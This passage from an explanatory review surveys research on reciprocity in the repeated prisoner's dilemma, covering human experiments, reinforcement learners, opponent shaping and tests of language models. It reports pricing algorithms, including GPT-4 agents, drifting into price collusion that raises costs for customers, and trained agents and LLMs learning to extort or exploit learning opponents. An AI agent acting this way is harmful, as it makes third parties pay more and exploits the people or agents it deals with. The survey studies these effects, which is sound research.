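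Two of the four programs were extortionate and two were generous, with χ set to 3 in the strong version of each type and 1.5 in the mild version. A student maximised expected earnings against any of the four by always cooperating. If the students had done so, the extortionate programs would have earned the most.

| Program | Students | Program's earnings per round | Its earnings if the student always cooperated |
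|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 | €0.373 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 | €0.331 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 | €0.300 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 | €0.300 |

The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory requires, but they earned less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. Their cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extortionate programs it rose from 30% to 40%, a change that could easily be due to chance. In those last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

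Each ten-percentage-point drop in a student's cooperation rate cost the strongly extortionate program €0.029 per round and the student €0.011. Excluding the €10 attendance fee, students facing that program earned about €0.13 per round, but would have earned €0.19 by cooperating fully. Over 60 rounds, they gave up nearly €4 each and cost the program almost €11.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski attribute this mainly to a concern for fairness, and over half of the students reported that equality had affected their decisions. Another possible explanation is that 60 rounds were too few to work out a randomising opponent. They reply that the generous programs were just as hard to work out and offered similar rewards for cooperating, yet the students eventually cooperated with them.

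A larger experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play the two strong programs for either 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of them that the opponent was a computer. The generous program earned more at both lengths against students who weren't told. Against students who were, the two programs tied over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortioner earned 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. In those 500-round games, students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. So people can learn to accept a poor deal, but apparently only when they have plenty of time and no reason to think that a person is cheating them. An agent that openly plays as a machine may therefore be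 better able to extort people than one they take for human.

People also try extortion. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found experimentally that such attempts succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down. But in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners who stood to gain an outside bonus for winning kept extorting despite their victims' refusals.

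### Partners and rivals

The generous programs in the experiments belong to a broader class called partners. A partner strategy cooperates fully with its copy and is a Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can earn more than R against it. The extortionate programs belong to a second class, rivals, which never earn less than their opponents. ALLD is also a rival. ALLC is neither a partner nor a rival, because it lets an opponent earn T in every round. Researchers now sort the strategies of language models in the same way.

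For memory-one strategies, simple tests decide membership. In a very long game, a partner must open with cooperation, always continue after mutual cooperation, and satisfy

(T − R) p(DD) < (R − P)(1 − p(CD)) and (T − R) p(DC) < (R − S)(1 − p(CD)).

For GTFT with the standard payoffs, these conditions reduce to g < 1/2 and g < 1/3, which limit how generous it can safely be. A rival must never cooperate in the first round or after mutual defection, and p(CD) + p(DC) must not exceed 1. For the χ = 3 extortioner, that sum is 0.77.

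In a game that is likely to end, a strategy can't be both a partner and a rival, because a partner has to risk being exploited once in its opening moves and a rival can't take that risk. In an endless game without mistakes, one round makes no difference and TFT is both, but mistakes ruin its cooperation with copies of itself. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched exhaustively for strategies that combine the two roles and singled out one they call CAPRI, after its rules: cooperate, accept punishment, punish, recover, and otherwise defect. CAPRI has to remember more than one round. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), however, in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, identified partner strategies that sustain cooperation even when the opponent remembers more rounds than they do.

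Selection favours partner strategies when populations are large, games are long, cooperation is valuable and mistakes are rare. It favours rival strategies in small populations and short games. Population size matters because a tit-for-tat player outscores a defector only if it also meets others who cooperate. In a population of two there are no others, and a player gains as much advantage by lowering its opponent's score as by raising its own.

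### The price of refusing

Against a χ = 3 extortioner that never changes its strategy, an agent that plays TFT scores 0.91 points per round less than it would by cooperating unconditionally, a loss of nearly half. GTFT scores 0.37 less. Neither strategy gains anything in return, so an agent that cares only about its own score in that match should cooperate unconditionally, even though the extortioner gains more.

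Refusing extortion can benefit an agent if the extortioner also adapts to its own score. An extortioner facing ALLC has no reason to become fairer, because it earns 3.73 rather than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Facing GTFT, it would raise its score from 2.62 to 2.80 by halving χ to 1.5, and to 3 by cooperating fully. *Outlearning extortioners* develops this idea and calls strategies "unbending" if they resist extortion and so foster fairness. An extortioner facing TFT has a stronger reason to relent, because it earns only 1 point until it does, but the TFT player also scores lower than a GTFT player would in the meantime.

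An agent that holds out for six rounds with TFT loses about as much as it gains back from five later rounds of mutual cooperation. With GTFT, one later round makes up for about three rounds of holding out. An agent that can't tell whether its opponent will ever adapt therefore has some reason to prefer GTFT, because it loses less if the opponent never adapts, and an extortioner still does better by cooperating.

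## Do agents that learn by trial and error become reciprocal?

Extortion works best on an opponent that shifts towards whatever earns more points. Reinforcement learning, the standard method for building agents that learn by trial and error, produces such opponents, because the agent tries moves and repeats those that earn more points. Nobody writes a rule such as TFT into the agent, so if it ends up reciprocating, it must be because reciprocating earned points during training.

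### What a learner picks up from tit-for-tat

Q-learning is the simplest widely used method. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each combination of situation and move. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total points that will follow if the agent makes that move now and its best moves afterwards. After every round the agent adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

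Here s is the situation, a is the move, r is the points earned and s′ is the new situation. The maximum is taken over the next move a′. The learning rate α sets how much one round changes the estimate, and the agent's discount factor δ weights future points as a continuation probability would. The agent usually makes the move with the higher Q-value, but sometimes explores by trying the other.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, paired Q-learners of several designs with TFT, and all of them learned to play optimally against it. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, the Q-values they would need to find are these:

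| TFT is about to | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 29.3 |
| Defect | 27 | 25.3 |

Cooperating is better in both rows, but only by 0.7 points in the first, so the agent's estimates have to be accurate to within about 2% before it reliably cooperates. A less patient agent learns to alternate between cooperating and defecting if δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to defect all the time if δ is below 1/4.

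The patient agent doesn't become reciprocal, however. It learns to cooperate whatever happened in the last round, which makes it an unconditional cooperator (ALLC). TFT never defects unprovoked, so training against it doesn't reward retaliation, and a defector the agent met later could easily exploit it.

### Two learners at once

Sandholm and Crites also paired Q-learners with each other, and all of them had difficulty. The update rule works reliably when the agent's surroundings respond to its moves in a fixed way, as TFT does. But another learner changes its strategy as it learns, so each agent's value estimates keep going out of date. The agents that did best remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer.

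Independent learners usually end up defecting because of what happens in the first few rounds of training. An untrained partner moves more or less at random, whatever the agent has just done. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, defecting earns an average of 3 points and cooperating earns 1.5, so both agents start to defect more often. After that, an agent that tries cooperating nearly always meets a defection and gets nothing. Cooperating would earn more if the partner rewarded it, but the partner sees cooperation too rarely to learn to do so.

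*A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) shows a flaw in the argument that Q-learning agents without memory must end up in mutual defection. According to that argument, once both agents stop changing, each faces a fixed environment, in which Q-learning finds the best reply. When both agents play best replies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and without memory the only one is mutual defection.

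This argument has a gap, because an agent's estimate of the payoff from a move it no longer makes can be badly out of date. Waltman and Kaymak analysed agents with a learning rate of 1, so the Q-value of each move is the last payoff it earned. Suppose both agents are cooperating, and the last time either defected, both did. Each agent's Q-values are then 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection, even though defecting now would earn 5.

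If one of two cooperating agents defects while exploring, it gets 5 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and also switches to defection. Both then earn 1. The agent that defected first still values cooperation at 3, so it tries cooperating once more and gets 0. From then on, both value cooperation at 0 and defection at 1, and they leave mutual defection only if both explore cooperation in the same round.

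Which state lasts longer depends on how the agents explore. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent tries a move less often the worse it looks. One agent's exploration is enough to end mutual cooperation, and the move it has to try looks worse by R − P. Ending mutual defection takes two explorations at once, each of a move that looks worse by P − S. If exploration is very rare, the agents therefore settle on cooperation when

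R − P > 2(P − S),

and on defection when the inequality is reversed. With Axelrod's payoffs both sides equal 2, so his game sits exactly on the border. Waltman and Kaymak found experimentally that the result holds up fairly well when the learning rate is below 1 and exploration is more frequent.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes simulations in which joint cooperation pays well and pairs of memoryless Q-learners cycle between cooperation and defection. When both drift into defection, their estimated value of defecting falls almost immediately, and they go back to cooperating. An observer who saw only the moves could easily mistake this cycle for punishment and forgiveness, but it isn't reciprocity, because an agent without memory can't choose its move in response to its partner's defection.

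### Q-learners that remember one round

Real retaliation becomes possible when each agent remembers the last round. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) lists the strategies that a pair of such agents can settle on: always defecting (ALLD), grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS).

TFT isn't on the list because retaliating against a lone defection isn't the best move in a long game, which is also why its threat to retaliate isn't credible. A Q-learner that explores will eventually visit every situation and learn the best move in each, so it would learn to overlook the defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, WSLS is only borderline stable and isn't on the list either, so grim trigger is the only cooperative rule left.

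With payoffs more favorable to cooperation, Bertrand and colleagues proved that two agents can learn to move from constant defection to WSLS. The agents start with optimistic Q-values, which overestimate what each move will earn. At first both defect, and their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection falls until cooperating looks better. They then cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so the two outcomes alternate. This lowers the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation until the agents keep cooperating. With a low learning rate and little exploration, they reach a cooperative rule with high probability. When exploration was too frequent (ε = 0.2), none of the 100 runs did. Agents that used a neural network instead of a table of Q-values followed a similar course and reached WSLS after about 6,000 training steps.

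The proof depends on self-play, in which the two players share one Q-table. Their strategies therefore change at the same moment, and neither can learn to exploit the other. Separate tables make cooperation less certain but don't rule it out. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023), each agent learns for itself, and patience, a low exploration rate and a small learning rate favour cooperation.

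Many simulations of learning programs that set prices let exploration fade away over time. An agent in use would probably have to go on exploring, because its surroundings change, and then the pair never settles for good. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore asked what share of the time such agents spend cooperating. They reasoned that a rule lasts longer if its Q-values are further apart, since random fluctuations then take longer to reverse their order. If exploration is rare, a WSLS player's narrowest margin is what it would lose by defecting after mutual cooperation, and an ALLD player's is what it would lose by cooperating once. WSLS should dominate when

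(R − T) + δ(R − P) > P − S.

For Axelrod's payoffs this would require δ to exceed 1.5, which is impossible. If T, R, P and S were 10, 8, 1 and 0, δ would have to exceed 0.43, or 0.54 if each agent moved at random in a tenth of the rounds.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. It was very accurate about where agents would both defect most of the time, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant guess gets at most 0.5. It was much less accurate about where they would both cooperate most of the time (0.6 to 0.7), because near the border the agents spend many rounds with one defecting and the other cooperating. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared. Independent Q-learners are therefore unlikely to become reciprocal in Axelrod's own game, though they may well do so in games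 with a smaller temptation payoff.

### Taking the other's learning into account

Independent learners do not account for how their moves affect what their partner learns. Methods that account for this effect are called opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA.

Let x stand for the numbers that define one agent's strategy, here its five cooperation probabilities, and y for the partner's. V₁(x, y) and V₂(x, y) are the discounted scores the two can expect. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, finds the small change in x that would raise V₁ fastest and takes a step of size α in that direction:

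x ← x + α ∂V₁/∂x.

The partner's strategy y enters this formula as a constant. A LOLA agent instead looks at the score it would get after the partner's next learning step, V₁(x, y + Δy). It takes the partner to be a naive learner with step size β, so that Δy = β ∂V₂/∂y. For small steps,

V₁(x, y + Δy) ≈ V₁(x, y) + Δy · ∂V₁/∂y.

Since Δy itself depends on x, the agent can choose x partly for its effect on where the partner goes next. The LOLA update is

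x ← x + α [∂V₁/∂x + β (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)].

The added term is the agent's potential gain from a change in its partner's strategy, multiplied by the agent's influence over that change.

The donation game shows why this leads towards TFT. The partner gains by cooperating once more only if (p − q)b > c, where p and q are the agent's chances of cooperating after the partner cooperates and after it defects. A naive agent whose partner doesn't respond to it will lower both p and q, because each act of cooperation reduces its payoff by c. The added term pushes p up and q down, because a wider gap between them gives the partner more reason to learn to cooperate, and the partner's cooperation is worth b to the agent. If the term is strong enough to outweigh the loss of c, p ends up near 1 and q near 0.

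Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents with δ = 0.96 and payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, so that steady cooperation earns −1 per round and steady defection −2. Naive pairs averaged −1.98 and LOLA pairs −1.06. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games instead of computing them exactly, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17. The reported frequency of TFT was 81% for LOLA with exact derivatives and 66% with estimated ones, against about 20% for naive learners. The naive figure probably includes behaviour that merely overlaps with TFT, such as defecting after a defection. It can't be the share of pairs that cooperated, because the naive average would then have been about −1.8.

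### A shaper meets a naive learner

In mixed pairs, the LOLA agent comes out ahead. The table gives average points per round, with the row agent's score first:

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

The naive learner scores lower than its LOLA partner, but higher than it would with another naive learner. Two designers choosing between the methods in the table would face no dilemma, because LOLA is the better choice whichever method the other picks, and both do best if both pick it. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which expects its partner to be a LOLA agent. Against an ordinary LOLA agent it scored −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA gets.

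LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, which involves longer sequences of moves. A red and a blue agent walk around a grid and earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately, whereas about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This version of LOLA has direct access to the partner's parameters, which a real competitor would be unlikely to share. When the agents had to infer the parameters from the partner's behaviour, the share of coins in their own colour fell to about 60%, not far above chance.

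A second weakness is that a LOLA agent assumes its partner is naive, which is false when the partner is also a LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without being shaped itself. The pair can then move away from outcomes that should be stable. *LOQA* (2024) lists several attempted fixes, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable variant.

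### Why shaping ends in cooperation

LOLA's success didn't explain why two agents that can each steer a learner would end up with a fair bargain. Such an agent should steer the learner into a bargain that favors itself, as Press and Dyson's extortioners do. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an answer by separating the stages of the process.

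Their learning-aware agents do not need access to their partners' internal workings. A naive partner plays a batch of games, updates its strategy and plays again. The learning-aware agent observes the whole series and only then adjusts its own strategy, to maximise its total score over all the games. A move that loses points now can therefore be credited with improving the partner's play several games later.

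These agents became extortionate when trained only against naive learners, even if they started from pure defection. Meulemans and colleagues then trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative. Each pressed the other to cooperate more, which made cooperation the profitable response.

The two stages can also run at the same time. Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other in a group that also included naive agents, but everybody defected in a group made up only of learning-aware ones. Without naive partners, agents never see that their moves change how another agent learns, so they don't learn that a conditional strategy is worth having.

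This also explains why LOLA agents cooperate, and one case in which they stop. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current strategy. If the agent looks only one or a few steps ahead, the modeled learner still resembles the actual partner, and the agent learns both lessons at once. As Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of steps, the modeled learner moved further from the actual partner, and LOLA pairs stopped cooperating. The pairs scored badly because each agent was trying to extort the other, not because they had become plain defectors. A new naive learner gave in to extortion when it trained against a strategy with 20 steps of look-ahead.

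The results carried over to neural networks that had to infer from play what kind of partner they faced, but they depended heavily on the details of the training method. When the same network was trained in the same mixed group with an older shaping rule, M-FOS, it learned to defect, apparently because that rule gives too much weight to the current game relative to later ones. In a simplified two-player version of the game CleanUp, where apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river, agents trained with the new method shared the cleaning more fairly and spent less time disabling each other.

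### Working out the partner during play

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that most of this machinery may be unnecessary. Their agents are sequence models, neural networks that take in the whole history of a game and can adapt to it without any change to the networks themselves, just as language models adapt to a prompt.

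Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against a fixed memory-one strategy with randomly chosen probabilities. It was not told which kind of partner it had. The learners ended up cooperating with each other under two quite different training methods, one of them a standard algorithm, in runs from ten random starting points.

The agents defected in two variants of the experiment. In one, they met only other learners. In the other, they met the original mix of partners but were told each partner's type at the start. An agent that knows its partner's type doesn't have to learn how to identify it, and can have a separate policy for each type. Cooperation depended on the agents having to adapt during the game.

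Weis and colleagues studied the steps towards cooperation separately. An agent trained only on the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner within a game and move to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because it could influence an opponent that adapts to whatever earns reward. When they trained two of these extortioners against each other, both moved towards cooperation. Each agent in the mixed group adapts quickly within a game, like a naive learner, and also learns slowly across games through changes to its network, like a shaper.

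Every game had exactly 100 rounds, so backward induction implies defection in every round. Weis and colleagues say that their small networks behave roughly as if the game had no end. A more capable learner might discover last-round defection, and cooperation could then unravel from there, so the result is less likely to hold for large models than the similarity in design suggests.

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, build reciprocity more directly into the learning process. In their "learning tit-for-tat", each agent follows a training plan that maximises an agreed measure of joint welfare, and punishes its counterpart if it detects the counterpart departing from the plan. The designers must agree on the measure beforehand, which the shaping methods do not require.

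### Training language models in social dilemmas

A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness and cooperation before any reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't start from random moves. This might help it avoid the mistakes that simpler learners make in early rounds.

Trial and error alone does not seem to be enough to make agents reciprocal. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning pushed initially cooperative models towards greedy play. As a remedy, it tests Advantage Alignment, a method derived from LOLA that needs little enough computation to be used on large models. Models trained this way earned more together and were still hard for greedy agents to exploit, which is roughly what tit-for-tat was admired for.

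*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapts the other line of work, in which the shaper learns by watching its partner change over many games. The trained models could steer a learning opponent into exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma. The same method improved coordination in games where the two sides' interests were more aligned. As with the smaller networks, whether shaping leads to exploitation or coordination depends on whom the model trains against.

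### When the moves are prices

In the games so far, cooperation has benefited every player, but it can also harm people outside the game. Two shops that sell the same product face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the rival. When the shops cooperate, their customers, who are not players, pay more. By 2015, according to Bertrand and colleagues, a third of the largest independent sellers on Amazon were using software to set prices.

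In the best-known experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let Q-learners set prices in a simulated market where they could communicate only through those prices. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. To find out why, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high level. This temporary punishment followed by forgiveness made undercutting unprofitable, and it is much closer to TFT or WSLS than to grim trigger.

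Some researchers doubt that the algorithms learned to punish. Meylahn and Schäfer cite work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who argue that the high prices come largely from the way exploration fades out in these simulations, and that the apparent punishment may be a by-product of the learning process. On this view, the agents stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would earn them more. Meylahn and Schäfer's own simulations answer part of the objection, since cooperation could dominate even though exploration never stopped. But their agents chose between two moves, not among many prices, and Meylahn and Schäfer caution that the result doesn't amount to collusion unless firms would also have a reason to adopt such algorithms.

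Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found some evidence in a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widespread after 2017. They couldn't observe which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. When a station with nearby competitors adopted the software, its margins rose only if the competitors adopted it too. This would be expected if the programs had stopped undercutting each other, but it is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station judge demand. The study doesn't show how the programs might have done this, and prices can stay high without any retaliation, as they did with the memoryless Q-learners.

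Meylahn and Schäfer note that collusion between algorithms is most likely legal under current antitrust rules, which makes it hard to act against sellers whose programs arrived at high prices independently. A ban on programs that punish price cuts would miss cases where something other than punishment keeps prices high.

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds to settle, which made them look impractical for a real shop. Language models remove that obstacle because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, which the researchers traced partly to the agents trying to avoid a price war. Small, innocent-looking changes to the wording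 of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went, so a seller could end up with a colluding agent without asking for one.

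## How do language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma?

A language model can play the repeated prisoner's dilemma without special training, because the rules fit into a short prompt. How it plays depends on the text it learned from and on its developer's later training, so researchers have to test its behavior by experiment. Results differ so much between versions that a finding about "GPT" or "Llama" means little without the version number.

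### Unforgiving or too nice?

Two early studies seemed to reach opposite conclusions. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) ran ten-round games with payoffs T, R, P and S of 10, 8, 5 and 0, and told the models how many rounds there would be. GPT-4 cooperated throughout with partners that always cooperated. But when a program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Changing the names of the options, their order or the cover story made little difference.

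Not forgiving the program also raised GPT-4's score. The program cooperated from the second round on whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting in those nine rounds earned GPT-4 90 points, while cooperating would have earned 72. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again after the program's defection.

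In "Nicer than humans" (2025), by contrast, Nicoló Fontana, Francesco Pierri and Luca Maria Aiello had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), all three models cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. Pal and colleagues add that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 didn't retaliate even when the opponent cooperated less than 30% of the time. A random opponent doesn't reward cooperation, so with the standard payoffs, cooperating with one that cooperates 30% of the time earns an average of 1.3 points less per round than defecting.

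The two studies disagree mainly because they tested different models. They agree on Llama 2, which both included and which cooperated in all ten rounds of Akata and colleagues' games, even against a program that always defected. Fontana and colleagues' Llama 3 behaved much like grim trigger, as GPT-4 did. The studies also used different opponents. A program that defects once and then cooperates tests whether a model forgives, while a random opponent mostly tests whether it retaliates.

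GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 played differently from earlier versions of those models. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 defected in every round once they mentioned any chance, however small, of the game ending after a round, but Pal and colleagues saw no such effect in GPT-4o. Pal and colleagues also found Llama 3.3 rather too cooperative, unlike the Llama 3 that Fontana and colleagues tested.

### Five models, move by move

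Pal and colleagues asked each model for its move in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, fifty times per situation. They called the options L and R, used the standard payoffs, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. The table shows how many times out of fifty each model cooperated.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest strategy |
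|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | WSLS |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between WSLS and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | GTFT |

None of the five models played tit-for-tat. All of them kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and four always retaliated when exploited. They differed most in what they did after their own defections. Claude Sonnet 4 always went back to cooperating after exploiting the other player, while GPT-4o never did.

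Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic, so fifty identical answers are closer to one answer repeated than to fifty independent answers. For the same reason, Llama 3.3's 13 cooperative answers after being exploited may reflect a near tie between the two options rather than a policy of forgiving a quarter of defections.

In an endless game, all five strategies are partners, and therefore Nash equilibria. At δ = 0.99, only GPT-4o's and Llama 3.3's still are. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy narrowly fails, for the same reason as WSLS. A constant defector alternates between 5 points and 1, so it averages the same 3 points per round as a cooperator, but it gets the 5 first. It can therefore expect 301 points, compared with a cooperator's 300. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness, since it also retaliates after being exploited and always cooperates after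 mutual defection.

### Shorter games and costlier cooperation

Pal and colleagues next told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, which set the continuation probability δ at 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. In theory, players should forgive less when the game is likely to be shorter. At δ = 0.5, grim trigger only just deters defection and TFT no longer does.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers at all four values of δ. Its forgiveness left it open to exploitation at δ = 0.5, where a player that always defects against Forgiver earns 7.3 points, compared with 6 for cooperating. Llama 3.3 switched to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a possible ending, and hardly changed after that. GPT-4o's willingness to cooperate after mutual defection varied without a clear pattern.

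Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adapted in the expected direction. After exploiting the other player, GPT-5 cooperated 43 times out of 50 at δ = 0.99 but only 9 times at δ = 0.5. Gemini became less likely to cooperate in the first round as δ fell. Neither model's strategy was a Nash equilibrium at any of the four values of δ, whereas Llama 3.3's was an equilibrium at all four and GPT-4o's at every value except 0.5. A model can therefore respond sensibly to a shorter game and still be exploitable, while another can be in equilibrium because it plays grim trigger whatever the value of δ.

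When Pal and colleagues described a single round with no further interaction, most of the models usually defected. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in fifty trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in eight, but Llama 3.3 cooperated every time.

Another set of prompts varied x, the number of points a player gave up by cooperating. Each player got 10 points for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection. A player that exploited the other, by defecting while the other cooperated, got 10 + x and left the other with nothing. In a long game, a player that always defects against Forgiver averages 5 + x points per round, so Forgiver deters defection only up to x = 5. Claude Sonnet 4 kept playing Forgiver up to x = 9, where a player that always defected would average 14 points against it, compared with 10 for cooperating, and leave it with 4.5. GPT-5 did adjust. After exploiting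 the other player, it cooperated 32 times out of 50 at x = 1 and only 11 times at x = 9.

Claude Sonnet 4 did not change its strategy until x = 10, where mutual defection and mutual cooperation have the same payoff and the dilemma disappears. It then played TFT exactly, the only time any of the five models did so in the one-round-memory experiments.

When Pal and colleagues told five models that the game would last ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. All five cooperated in every round when told instead that it would last *at least* ten rounds.

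### Why Forgiver won the round-robins

Pal and colleagues then calculated how the inferred strategies would score against one another for fifteen versions of the prompt that didn't push the models towards competition or altruism, including those with different values of δ and different costs. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy, which was nearly always Forgiver, came first in twelve of the fifteen tournaments when strategies also played their own copies and in eleven when they didn't, and it never placed below third.

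The margins could be tiny, though. With the original prompt, GPT-5's strategy came first with a total of 14.9793 points per round over its five matches, and Claude Sonnet 4's came second with 14.9792. In most matches, both players cooperated throughout. The scores differed mainly because of how the strategies responded to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which sometimes defected in the first round. GPT-4o finished fourth because its strategy, grim trigger, cannot recover from an opening defection as Forgiver can.

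No strategy in that tournament always defected. Against an opponent that always defects, Forgiver earns only half as much as TFT or grim trigger in a long game. Its success therefore shows that forgiveness works well among models that usually cooperate and occasionally defect by mistake. That may describe these five models with a neutral prompt, but they behave very differently with other prompts.

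### What one added sentence does

Pal and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding one sentence to the original prompt and asking the same questions again. The last column of the table shows the average points per round in a tournament at δ = 0.99 among the five resulting strategies, including matches between copies of the same strategy.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Average points |
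|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Near WSLS | Grim trigger | Near Forgiver | Near GTFT | 2.97 |
| "Play like a pro." | Near WSLS | Near grim trigger | Near grim trigger | Near WSLS | Grim trigger | 2.96 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | ALLD | Near ALLD | Near ALLD | Near WSLS | Grim trigger | 1.48 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | Near ALLD | Near grim trigger | 1.09 |
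| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | ALLC | Near Forgiver | ALLC | Near Forgiver | Near Forgiver | 3.00 |
| "Be a saint." | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | Near Forgiver | 3.00 |

When told to get more points than the other agent, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o never cooperated in any situation, and GPT-5 cooperated in only 2 of 250 answers. This was a sensible way to follow the instruction, since an agent that always defects (ALLD) never scores fewer points than its opponent. Llama 3.3 played grim trigger instead and earned the most points of the five, although it lost its matches against the defectors.

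The response to "Maximize your own number of points" is harder to justify. The original prompt already defined the models' final reward as their total number of points, so the sentence gave them no new goal. Three of them still switched to defecting always or nearly always, and their average fell to about 1.36 points per round, less than half of what they had scored without the sentence. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 kept cooperating with each other and scored higher than the other three.

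People who send an agent to negotiate for them might well tell it to get as much as it can. This could backfire even if nobody else did the same. In a long game against the five original strategies, an agent that always defects would average about 2.4 points per round, about a fifth less than Claude Sonnet 4's original strategy, which averages almost 3. Its opponents would average roughly 0.65. Telling an agent to be kind can instead make it always cooperate (ALLC), which lets any defector exploit it.

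Pal and colleagues gave the models a separate standing instruction in every experiment to follow specified goals, which may have made them especially obedient. An agent with other standing instructions, such as to treat third parties fairly, might respond less strongly to the same sentence.

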